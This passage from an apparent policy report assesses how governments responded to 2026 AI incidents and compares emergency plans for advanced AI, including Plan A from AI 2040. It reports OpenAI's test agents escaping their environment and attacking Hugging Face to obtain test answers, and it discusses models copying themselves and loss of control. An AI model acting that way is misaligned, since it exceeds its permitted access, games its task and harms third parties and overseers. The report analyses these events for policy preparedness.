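The attorneys general went furthest, demanding in a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General's office (2026) that OpenAI stop internal tests that push its models to carry out advanced attacks until it could run them safely. The events of July showed that such tests are dangerous, but developers and the NSA also use them to find out how good a model is at hacking. A permanent halt would leave everyone knowing less about these abilities. The attorneys general would have needed a court to enforce their demand.

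The FTC can force companies to hand over documents, so its inquiry probably has the best chance of producing new facts. But Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. If so, it was not originally a response to that attack. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, so he is investigating companies whose voluntary cooperation the task force needs. Each job could make the other harder.

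### Lack of means or quiet work

The government may have played a small part in these events because it could not do more. Officials could not see into OpenAI's test environment, and no federal law generally required the company to report an escape. The attorneys general based their letter on news reports, and Warner got information by talking to OpenAI employees.

Officials still depended on OpenAI for the facts weeks after the attack had ended. This matters more than companies having acted first, which is unsurprising because the victim of a computer break-in usually notices before the police do.

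But the government has found ways to act against developers when it wanted to. It got Fable taken down in one evening, and in June it asked OpenAI to delay releases, which required no obvious legal power. After July 21 it could at least have asked OpenAI to stop running similar tests, and perhaps it did privately. A lack of means explains why officials knew so little before the attack, but it is a weaker explanation for how little they visibly did afterwards.

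Defenders of the administration can reply that officials were working out of sight and were right not to rush. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that in early August the White House was developing secret safety measures with AI companies. Fortune (2026) reports that the administration announced on August 3 that it had finished the framework for its voluntary reviews, but did not publish it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had seen a draft and suggested changes. Companies may speak more freely in private about a model's dangerous abilities, and publishing some of the details would help attackers.

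The encryption case supports this defense, because officials and companies evidently worked together for some time before the public heard anything, and then published useful advice. The review framework supports it less. *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* reports that the framework encouraged companies to share models as close to public release as possible and excluded models that anyone can download. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, long before the model would have been close to release.

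Secrecy also made the voluntary scheme harder to join. Semafor reported that some companies that had not attended the White House briefing might stay out because they did not know what they would be agreeing to. Adam Thierer, a free-market critic, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". He disagreed on most issues with the Democrats who wanted stricter rules, but neither he nor they could tell what the government had decided.

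The June directive suggests that the administration acted rashly. It arrived on a Friday evening with little explanation and led to the suspension of models for American customers whom it did not cover.

The two explanations fit different cases. The NSA already had the duty and the specialists to deal with encryption, and it worked quietly with the companies until it had advice to give. No agency had a comparable job for dealing with the agents that broke into Hugging Face. If an agency was working on the problem effectively in secret, we might expect some later sign, such as a rule requiring developers to report the next escape sooner. In early December the Super Intelligence Force was still studying whether to recommend such a rule.

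### A larger emergency

We can't infer from five cases in eight months how the government would handle a severe crisis. In July the agents were trying to get answers to a test, and the attack stopped before most officials knew about it. Nobody in government had to find running copies of a model or decide whether to shut down other people's computers, which are the hardest steps in the case of the model on rented computers. Anthropic obeyed the June directive although it disagreed with it, so officials didn't learn what would happen if a developer refused.

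The sample may be misleading, too. It includes only incidents that somebody noticed and disclosed, and most of the rogue behavior in it comes from OpenAI, which was searching its own logs after July. A developer that searched less carefully would have less to report. The sample might leave out the worst incidents if those are the best hidden, but it might also exaggerate the problem if companies under public pressure disclose many trivial ones.

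The government could do better in a larger emergency than it did in July. The president would give it his full attention, companies would lend their best people, and judges would probably tolerate improvised orders for a while. The government could also do much worse, especially if several models escaped at once.

Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it during the five days between its announcement and OpenAI's. That may be the clearest warning for a bigger crisis. The uncertainty did little harm in July because the attack had already stopped, but it would matter much more if attacks were still under way, as they were in RAND's game.

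## Other governments' preparations and plans written outside government

Britain, the European Union and China have each tried, at least in part, to plan for advanced AI, and so have several people outside government. Defenders of American policy can argue that nobody could write a good plan for a technology that changes this quickly. Comparing American policy with these other efforts helps separate the gaps that come from the difficulty of the problem from those that American leaders could have closed.

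### Britain

Britain's AI Security Institute is much better funded than CAISI, but like CAISI, it tests models by agreement with their developers and cannot stop a release. The two countries differ more in how they prepare for emergencies in general.

Britain assigns each serious risk to one department in advance. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) explains that this "lead government department" estimates how likely the risk is over the next two to five years and how much harm it could do. The department must also make sure that arrangements for response and recovery exist. Officials and outside experts agree on a reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk. In an update on its response to the COVID-19 inquiry, the UK government reported that the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government, has written internal plans for the catastrophic risks, with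 rough thresholds for taking charge itself. A similar plan for AI would pass the owner test and probably the trigger test.

It is unclear whether Britain has a credible plan for advanced AI. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, told Parliament in February 2026 that the 2025 National Risk Register treated AI as a "chronic risk". The register mainly covers acute risks such as floods and terrorist attacks, while the government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 slower ones. A new edition of the register came out on July 14, 2026, the day after OpenAI's agents finished attacking Hugging Face. Defence Online (2026) reports that it added seven risks, including several cyber threats. In a plan published with the new edition, the Cabinet Office still listed AI under "longer term challenges" and promised to "continue to explore" them.

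Job losses and fake news are chronic risks in this sense because they cause damage gradually. An escaped model could become an emergency within hours. If officials class AI only as a chronic risk, no department necessarily has to write a worst-case scenario for an escape or decide when the Cabinet Office should take over. But Jarvis also said that the science department keeps its own register of AI risks, which includes loss of control. In March its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government was preparing for "the possibility of very rapid progress". The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five possible futures that policymakers can use to test their plans. British officials have clearly thought about the danger, whether or not they have written a plan for the first few hours of an emergency.

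Britain also plans by capability, somewhat as Mengesha and colleagues recommend. Its 2026 National Capabilities Assessment covers 23 capabilities for responding to emergencies. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that officials can't predict every crisis, so they use stockpiles and expert response teams to prepare for consequences that many crises share. A witness told Parliament's National Resilience Committee that the government also plans separately for clusters of risks.

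General capabilities would be very useful after an AI-caused blackout, since hospitals need generators whatever cut the power. They would be much less useful for finding the model that caused it, and in their pilot, Mengesha and colleagues found existing institutions weakest on loss of control.

British ministers have a broader emergency power than any that American officials could clearly use against a cloud company. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets them make temporary regulations in a serious emergency, and those regulations could plausibly include an order to switch machines off. Ministers didn't use the power even during COVID, and the government is preparing a review of the act.

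### The European Union

The EU has the clearest legal authority, and American companies that sell in Europe have to comply with its AI Act. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and test the models itself. The Commission can also order a developer to reduce a serious risk, and it can restrict a model on the European market or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act.

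A voluntary Code of Practice supplies much of the detail. Developers can follow it to show that they are complying with the law, while those that don't sign must show this another way. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the code with Chinese and American rules. A developer that follows the code must define tiers of risk by what its models can do, including at least one tier that no current model has reached, and estimate when its models will pass the highest tier. Officials would therefore have some warning of a dangerous capability, whereas American officials now get such a warning only if a company chooses to give one.

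The code's deadlines for reporting incidents depend on severity. A developer has two days to report that its model has caused serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. A model copying itself out of its developer's network would probably count as such a breach. Five days is longer than the 72 hours in the FRONTIER Act, but the American bill is not yet law.

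The Commission's powers were four months old in early December, and a disputed order could easily take longer than that, so it is too early to judge the Commission by its use of them. The powers also have limits. Withdrawing a model from sale would do nothing about copies that had already escaped, and it is unclear what the Commission could do about a model that a company in California uses only internally. Police and civil defense are mostly handled by the EU's 27 member governments, so the Commission would not be running the emergency response.

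### China

China has gone further in treating AI as a possible national emergency. In February 2025, as Zhang and colleagues recount, a new National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as dangers to monitor and prevent. In April, Xi Jinping called for systems of "early risk warning and emergency response" for AI.

Chinese law divides emergency management into four phases. Officials first try to prevent emergencies and prepare for them, then watch for signs of one and issue warnings, then respond and rescue people, and finally rebuild. In September 2025 TC260, a national standards committee, issued guidelines that apply these phases to generative AI. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. They advise companies to automatically monitor their models' inputs and outputs, and to assess their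 own response after an incident.

Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer AI services to the public to register their models and pass a security assessment before release if the services could influence opinion. The US federal government has no equivalent rule.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that China's assessment rules deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security, and much less with catastrophe. Companies have to show that a model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination and is reasonably reliable. A more detailed standard lists 31 risks, from forbidden content to violations of individual rights. Government advisers have published a framework that discusses weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, but companies don't have to follow it. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese developers voluntarily promised to test their models. DeepSeek has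 reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves, without publishing the results.

Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks and if-then commitments like those American developers have written for themselves. They compare this to fireproof building codes rather than fire escapes, so they concentrate on the first two phases and write much less about whether Chinese officials could carry out the third. The compulsory assessments cover services for the public, so similar rules in the United States might have missed the internal test that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

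| Government | Where it is more specific than Washington | What remains untested or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | One department owns each serious risk, and internal plans for catastrophic risks contain thresholds for central control | Whether an escaped model has a plan of its own, and whether emergency regulations would work against a cloud company |
| European Union | The Commission can test models, order changes and withdraw a model from the market | How it would use these powers in a crisis, and how it would work with 27 national governments |
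| China | Public AI services need a security assessment before release, and official guidelines cover all four phases of an emergency | Whether developers test for loss of control, and whether officials could stop a model that had spread |

Like the United States, all three are stronger on paper than they have proved in practice. Still, Britain's thresholds and the Commission's powers undercut the argument that nothing can be decided in advance, because neither depends on knowing which model will cause trouble.

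### How Plan A would work

The most detailed plan for advanced AI is *AI 2040*, a scenario released in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters that had published the forecast *AI 2027* the year before. In the scenario, governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The group calls it "the least bad plan we currently know of". The scenario runs year by year, with more than a dozen supplements on subjects such as verification and economics. American leaders in the story make only good decisions, while leaders elsewhere follow their own interests and cheat when it benefits them, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a writer who contributed to the project.

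In the late 2020s, several alarming models convince the president that AI is getting out of hand. Slowing down alone seems dangerous because China might go on without the United States, so the president proposes that the two countries regulate AI jointly. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes this as essentially an arms control deal. Because neither country trusts the other, the plan has to work even if both try to cheat:

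1. The two governments take control of the supply of new AI chips. Only a few companies design them and only a few factories make them, so inspectors can check that they go to licensed customers.
2. They locate the chips that already exist, using sales records and the fact that large data centers are hard to hide. The target is 98.5 percent.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centers, called "whitesites", which inspectors from the other country can visit. Monitoring equipment shows both sides what the computers are doing. The equipment would take a year or two to develop.
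4. From the early 2030s, companies train more capable models at these sites, below a ceiling that both governments raise together.
5. In the mid-2030s, development pauses at AIs about as capable as the best human experts. Under heavy guard, these AIs work on the alignment of still more capable systems.
6. Around 2040, if researchers are confident that the AIs are trustworthy, governments give them control over a few critical decisions, such as whether a nuclear launch can go ahead. Superintelligence comes after that.

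If researchers haven't solved alignment, the pause can continue indefinitely. But according to the plan, the agreement probably wouldn't last forever. Arms control between Washington and Moscow survived for decades before breaking down over Ukraine, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years.

Hidden chips also limit how long governments can wait. Suppose one secret project had all the chips that inspectors failed to find:

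98.5 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 66

If China hid 1.5 percent of its chips, the monitored chips would outnumber the secret ones by about 66 to 1. The team calculates that the secret project would then need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that people can't keep up. This assumes that inspectors find as much as the team expects. In a supplement quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, the team estimates that a Chinese effort starting a year before the deal could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the US unambiguous evidence. That range is the team's 80 percent interval, and according to the post, members had different intuitions about hidden projects and remain quite uncertain.

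The plan itself would give secret projects some help. It requires companies to publish almost everything about how they train models so that outsiders can spot dangerous methods, and a hidden laboratory could read this too. The team answers that such a laboratory could copy the methods but not the chips, and that the ceiling would hold back the most dangerous methods.

The costs are modest by the industry's standards. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, estimates that the initial monitoring hardware would cost under $10 billion and that each new data center would cost perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent more. In the scenario, only 8 percent of Americans still have paid jobs by 2036 or 2037, and a "citizen's dividend" supports the rest. The dividend is a much more definite answer to mass job loss than Washington has given, but it depends on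 AI making the economy grow faster than most economists expect.

### The other plans, and where to start

The group had been sorting possible futures into Plans A to D before it published the scenario. *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh's guest post on the project's blog, defines these plans.

| Plan | What happens | Washington's part |
|---|---|---|
| A | The United States and China agree to slow down, and each can check the other | Negotiates the deal and regulates American companies |
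| B, "burn the lead" | The United States gets at least a year ahead, then spends that year on alignment research | Coordinates willing developers and sabotages others, such as Chinese projects |
| C, "slowdown" | One or more fairly cautious companies pull ahead and later use the time they have gained for safety | Limited |
| D, "race" | The leading company is not worried about alignment, though a handful of its employees are | Some limited oversight at most |

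Marsh thinks plans C and D are the most likely and A the least. C and D mostly describe what companies do if officials leave the decisions to them, so they are hardly plans for a government. American policy at the end of 2026, with voluntary audits and no general duty to report an escape, seems closest to these two.

His early priorities are much easier to carry out than Plan A, and some would be useful even if China never signed anything. Congress would set up a two-year joint committee, with its own staff and subpoena power, to investigate how fast AI could develop. Senator Van Hollen supported a joint committee in 2026.

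Marsh also wants a registry showing where advanced chips are and who owns them. Officials could probably start collecting the American data under the Defense Production Act, which Biden used to demand reports from developers. In RAND's game, players wanted to shut down vulnerable machines but didn't know which ones mattered. With a registry, officials would at least know which data centers to call, though not which computers an escaped model was using.

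His third project is equipment that would let a data center run approved models but not train new ones. Without it, the only sure way to stop training is to shut down the machines, which would also cut off paying customers and give AI companies a strong reason to fight any deal. The government would fund the technology, test it in small data centers and train a few thousand installers and inspectors, a kind of staffing estimate that most official documents on AI lack.

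Marsh is less certain about export controls, on which the project's members disagree. Keeping chips from China may give the United States more time to work on safety and may make Beijing more willing to make a deal, but it may also convince Washington that it can win without one. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same, partly because Chinese developers build heavily on American progress.

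Other outsiders have written plans that don't require a deal with China. IFP wants CAISI to have a larger budget and to advise senior officials and developers directly, and it wants the White House to set clear roles. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* covers many of the same topics, and also proposes measures to extend the American lead over China and technology for checking compliance with international agreements. Officials could start on many of these proposals without first predicting when superintelligence will arrive.

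### Would either government sign?

Plan A has a good answer to how each country would know whether the other was cheating, but it is much weaker on how they would settle a disagreement. In one episode, set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a way for models to keep learning after release. American regulators want to ban it, but Chinese regulators don't. The president calls Xi, they threaten and shout at each other, and Xi eventually agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

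*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, argues that this leaves out half of the agreement, the rules for settling disputes. International agreements usually include such rules so that not everything depends on who is stronger. The omission matters more here because, if the deal collapsed, either country could destroy much of the other's computing power but would lose its own. This threat is supposed to discourage cheating, but a government might hesitate to accept it without knowing what would happen between the first complaint and the destruction of its data centers.

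One of the plan's co-authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and deliberately left it loose. He said that publishing research and threatening retaliation would already improve on the present situation, and invited critics to propose something better. His reply is a reasonable defense of the plan's direction, but the plan still doesn't meet the owner test at the point where it is most dangerous.

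The essay also doubts that China would want the deal. It puts the American lead in AI at perhaps eight months and points to China's lead in batteries, industrial robots and electricity. A government confident that it won't lose might not accept foreign inspectors. Plan A's author conceded that China would have less reason to sign if it were catching up, but said the United States would then have more reason to.

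In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that better monitoring equipment can't resolve the conflict between Washington and Beijing, because they would disagree about the outcome even if each knew exactly what the other was doing. Access to American research and time to catch up would attract Beijing, but those terms would probably make the deal unacceptable in Washington. If the agreement preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as containment.

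A third objection is that the plan threatens privacy, because inspectors would need physical access to the computers that run most of the world's AI, and governments might then be able to read what people ask it. The plan sets aside some computing for private use, but the critic sees little to stop a government from abandoning that protection. The author answered that other plans would be worse for privacy, because fewer companies would control the best AI and the public would see less of how they trained it. He also said Plan A could work with far more private use than the scenario allows.

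In a discussion with the AI Futures Project, one reader argued for a stricter plan. He said that controlling large data centers would not be enough if researchers could still publish a method that ran on ordinary computers. He wanted to restrict the sharing of research and, ideally, end most AI research. Kokotajlo's team had included a stricter alternative, Plan S, and the author who replied said it "might even be better than Plan A". But he worried that restricting speech among researchers would also make it harder for the public to judge the dangers.

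### A recommendation that depends on willing leaders

The objection most relevant to Washington's own plans is that Plan A starts by assuming good leadership. A reader of Astral Codex Ten called it "a work of fantasy" for that reason. Another reader, commenting on the project's announcement, noted that presidential candidates don't usually see AI and China as a single problem, and asked why a government worried about powerful AI companies wouldn't simply take them over.

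The team's announcement calls the plan "a recommendation, not a prediction". The team puts the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20 percent, and Kokotajlo thinks that even if it did, there would be roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe. Asked how the plan would get past the present government, one author said it "probably won't happen", but favored pitching it to the Trump administration and any later one.

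This is a fair defense of Plan A as advice. It would be odd to reject a proposal to change policy because current leaders prefer the existing one. Plan A also differs from the oil industry's spill plans in Alaska, because it gives low odds of success and doesn't tell the public that somebody is in control. But it is still advice, so it doesn't show that the government has a plan. Astral Codex Ten suggests using Plan A as a minimum standard, so that when a politician proposes a measure on AI, voters can ask whether that person has thought as carefully about where it leads.

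Of the seven tests, Plan A does best on the means of checking. Its triggers include the ceiling on capabilities and the pause at expert level, though officials would still have to agree on when a model had reached either. It is clear who would be responsible for American companies, since each country regulates its own, but not who would handle disputes between the two countries. Legal authority would need a good deal of work. A treaty requires the votes of two thirds of the senators present, and an executive agreement, which avoids the Senate, would be easier for a later president to leave. Nobody has rehearsed the inspections. Plan A gives rough costs, but the inspectors and most of the equipment do not yet exist.

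*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines the technical and political barriers to checking such agreements, so people outside Kokotajlo's group are also studying the problem. Even with excellent equipment, if an inspector found 2,000 chips missing, officials would have to decide whether a clerk had made a mistake or a secret project had begun, and how much to risk on that judgment.

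### Deterrence and calls to slow down

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) assumes that the great powers will not agree. It is by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. It proposes deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness.

They call their version of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country aggressively tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps by hacking it and, as a last resort, by attacking its data centers. Each government would know this and hold back. The three authors think the major powers are already more or less in this position. Nonproliferation would keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors, for instance by protecting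 chips and model weights from theft. Competitiveness means using AI to strengthen the economy and the armed forces.

A president could begin some of this with the powers and people already available. The United States has spies, military hackers and long experience with deterrence, and the strategy doesn't require China to sign anything. It would therefore do fairly well on authority, staff and survival. Deciding when to act would be harder. The critic of Plan A made this point about that plan's threat of retaliation: radar can detect a nuclear launch, but experts might never agree that a dangerous leap in AI had begun. A government considering sabotage would face the same uncertainty, and might start a war by acting on a suspicion or be too late if it waited for certainty.

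Marsh considers sabotage a terrible option, because it would gain less time than a deal and could plausibly lead to a world war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of sabotage can keep the peace. They could both be right if the threat keeps the peace only as long as nobody has to carry it out. Deterrence would also do little about an American company that lost control of a model by accident, and it might make the accident more dangerous, since Beijing could mistake the accident for an attack.

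*Pacing the Frontier*, the 2026 letter from AI company employees, appeals to the companies themselves. It is good evidence that many of the people who would have to carry out a slowdown want one. But they can't make their employers agree, and a company that agreed to slow down would still face competitors that hadn't.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that outside evaluators first work inside AI companies, that the industry then coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments finally cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally. An evaluator inside OpenAI that summer might have seen the security alerts that came before the break-in at Hugging Face. Whether this would have prevented the attack depends on whether the evaluator could have stopped the tests or told someone who could.

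Amodei's second step needs help from Washington because competitors that agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law, even if their motive is safety. The companies would probably want Congress to protect such an agreement, or at least want assurances from the Justice Department and the FTC that they would not challenge it.
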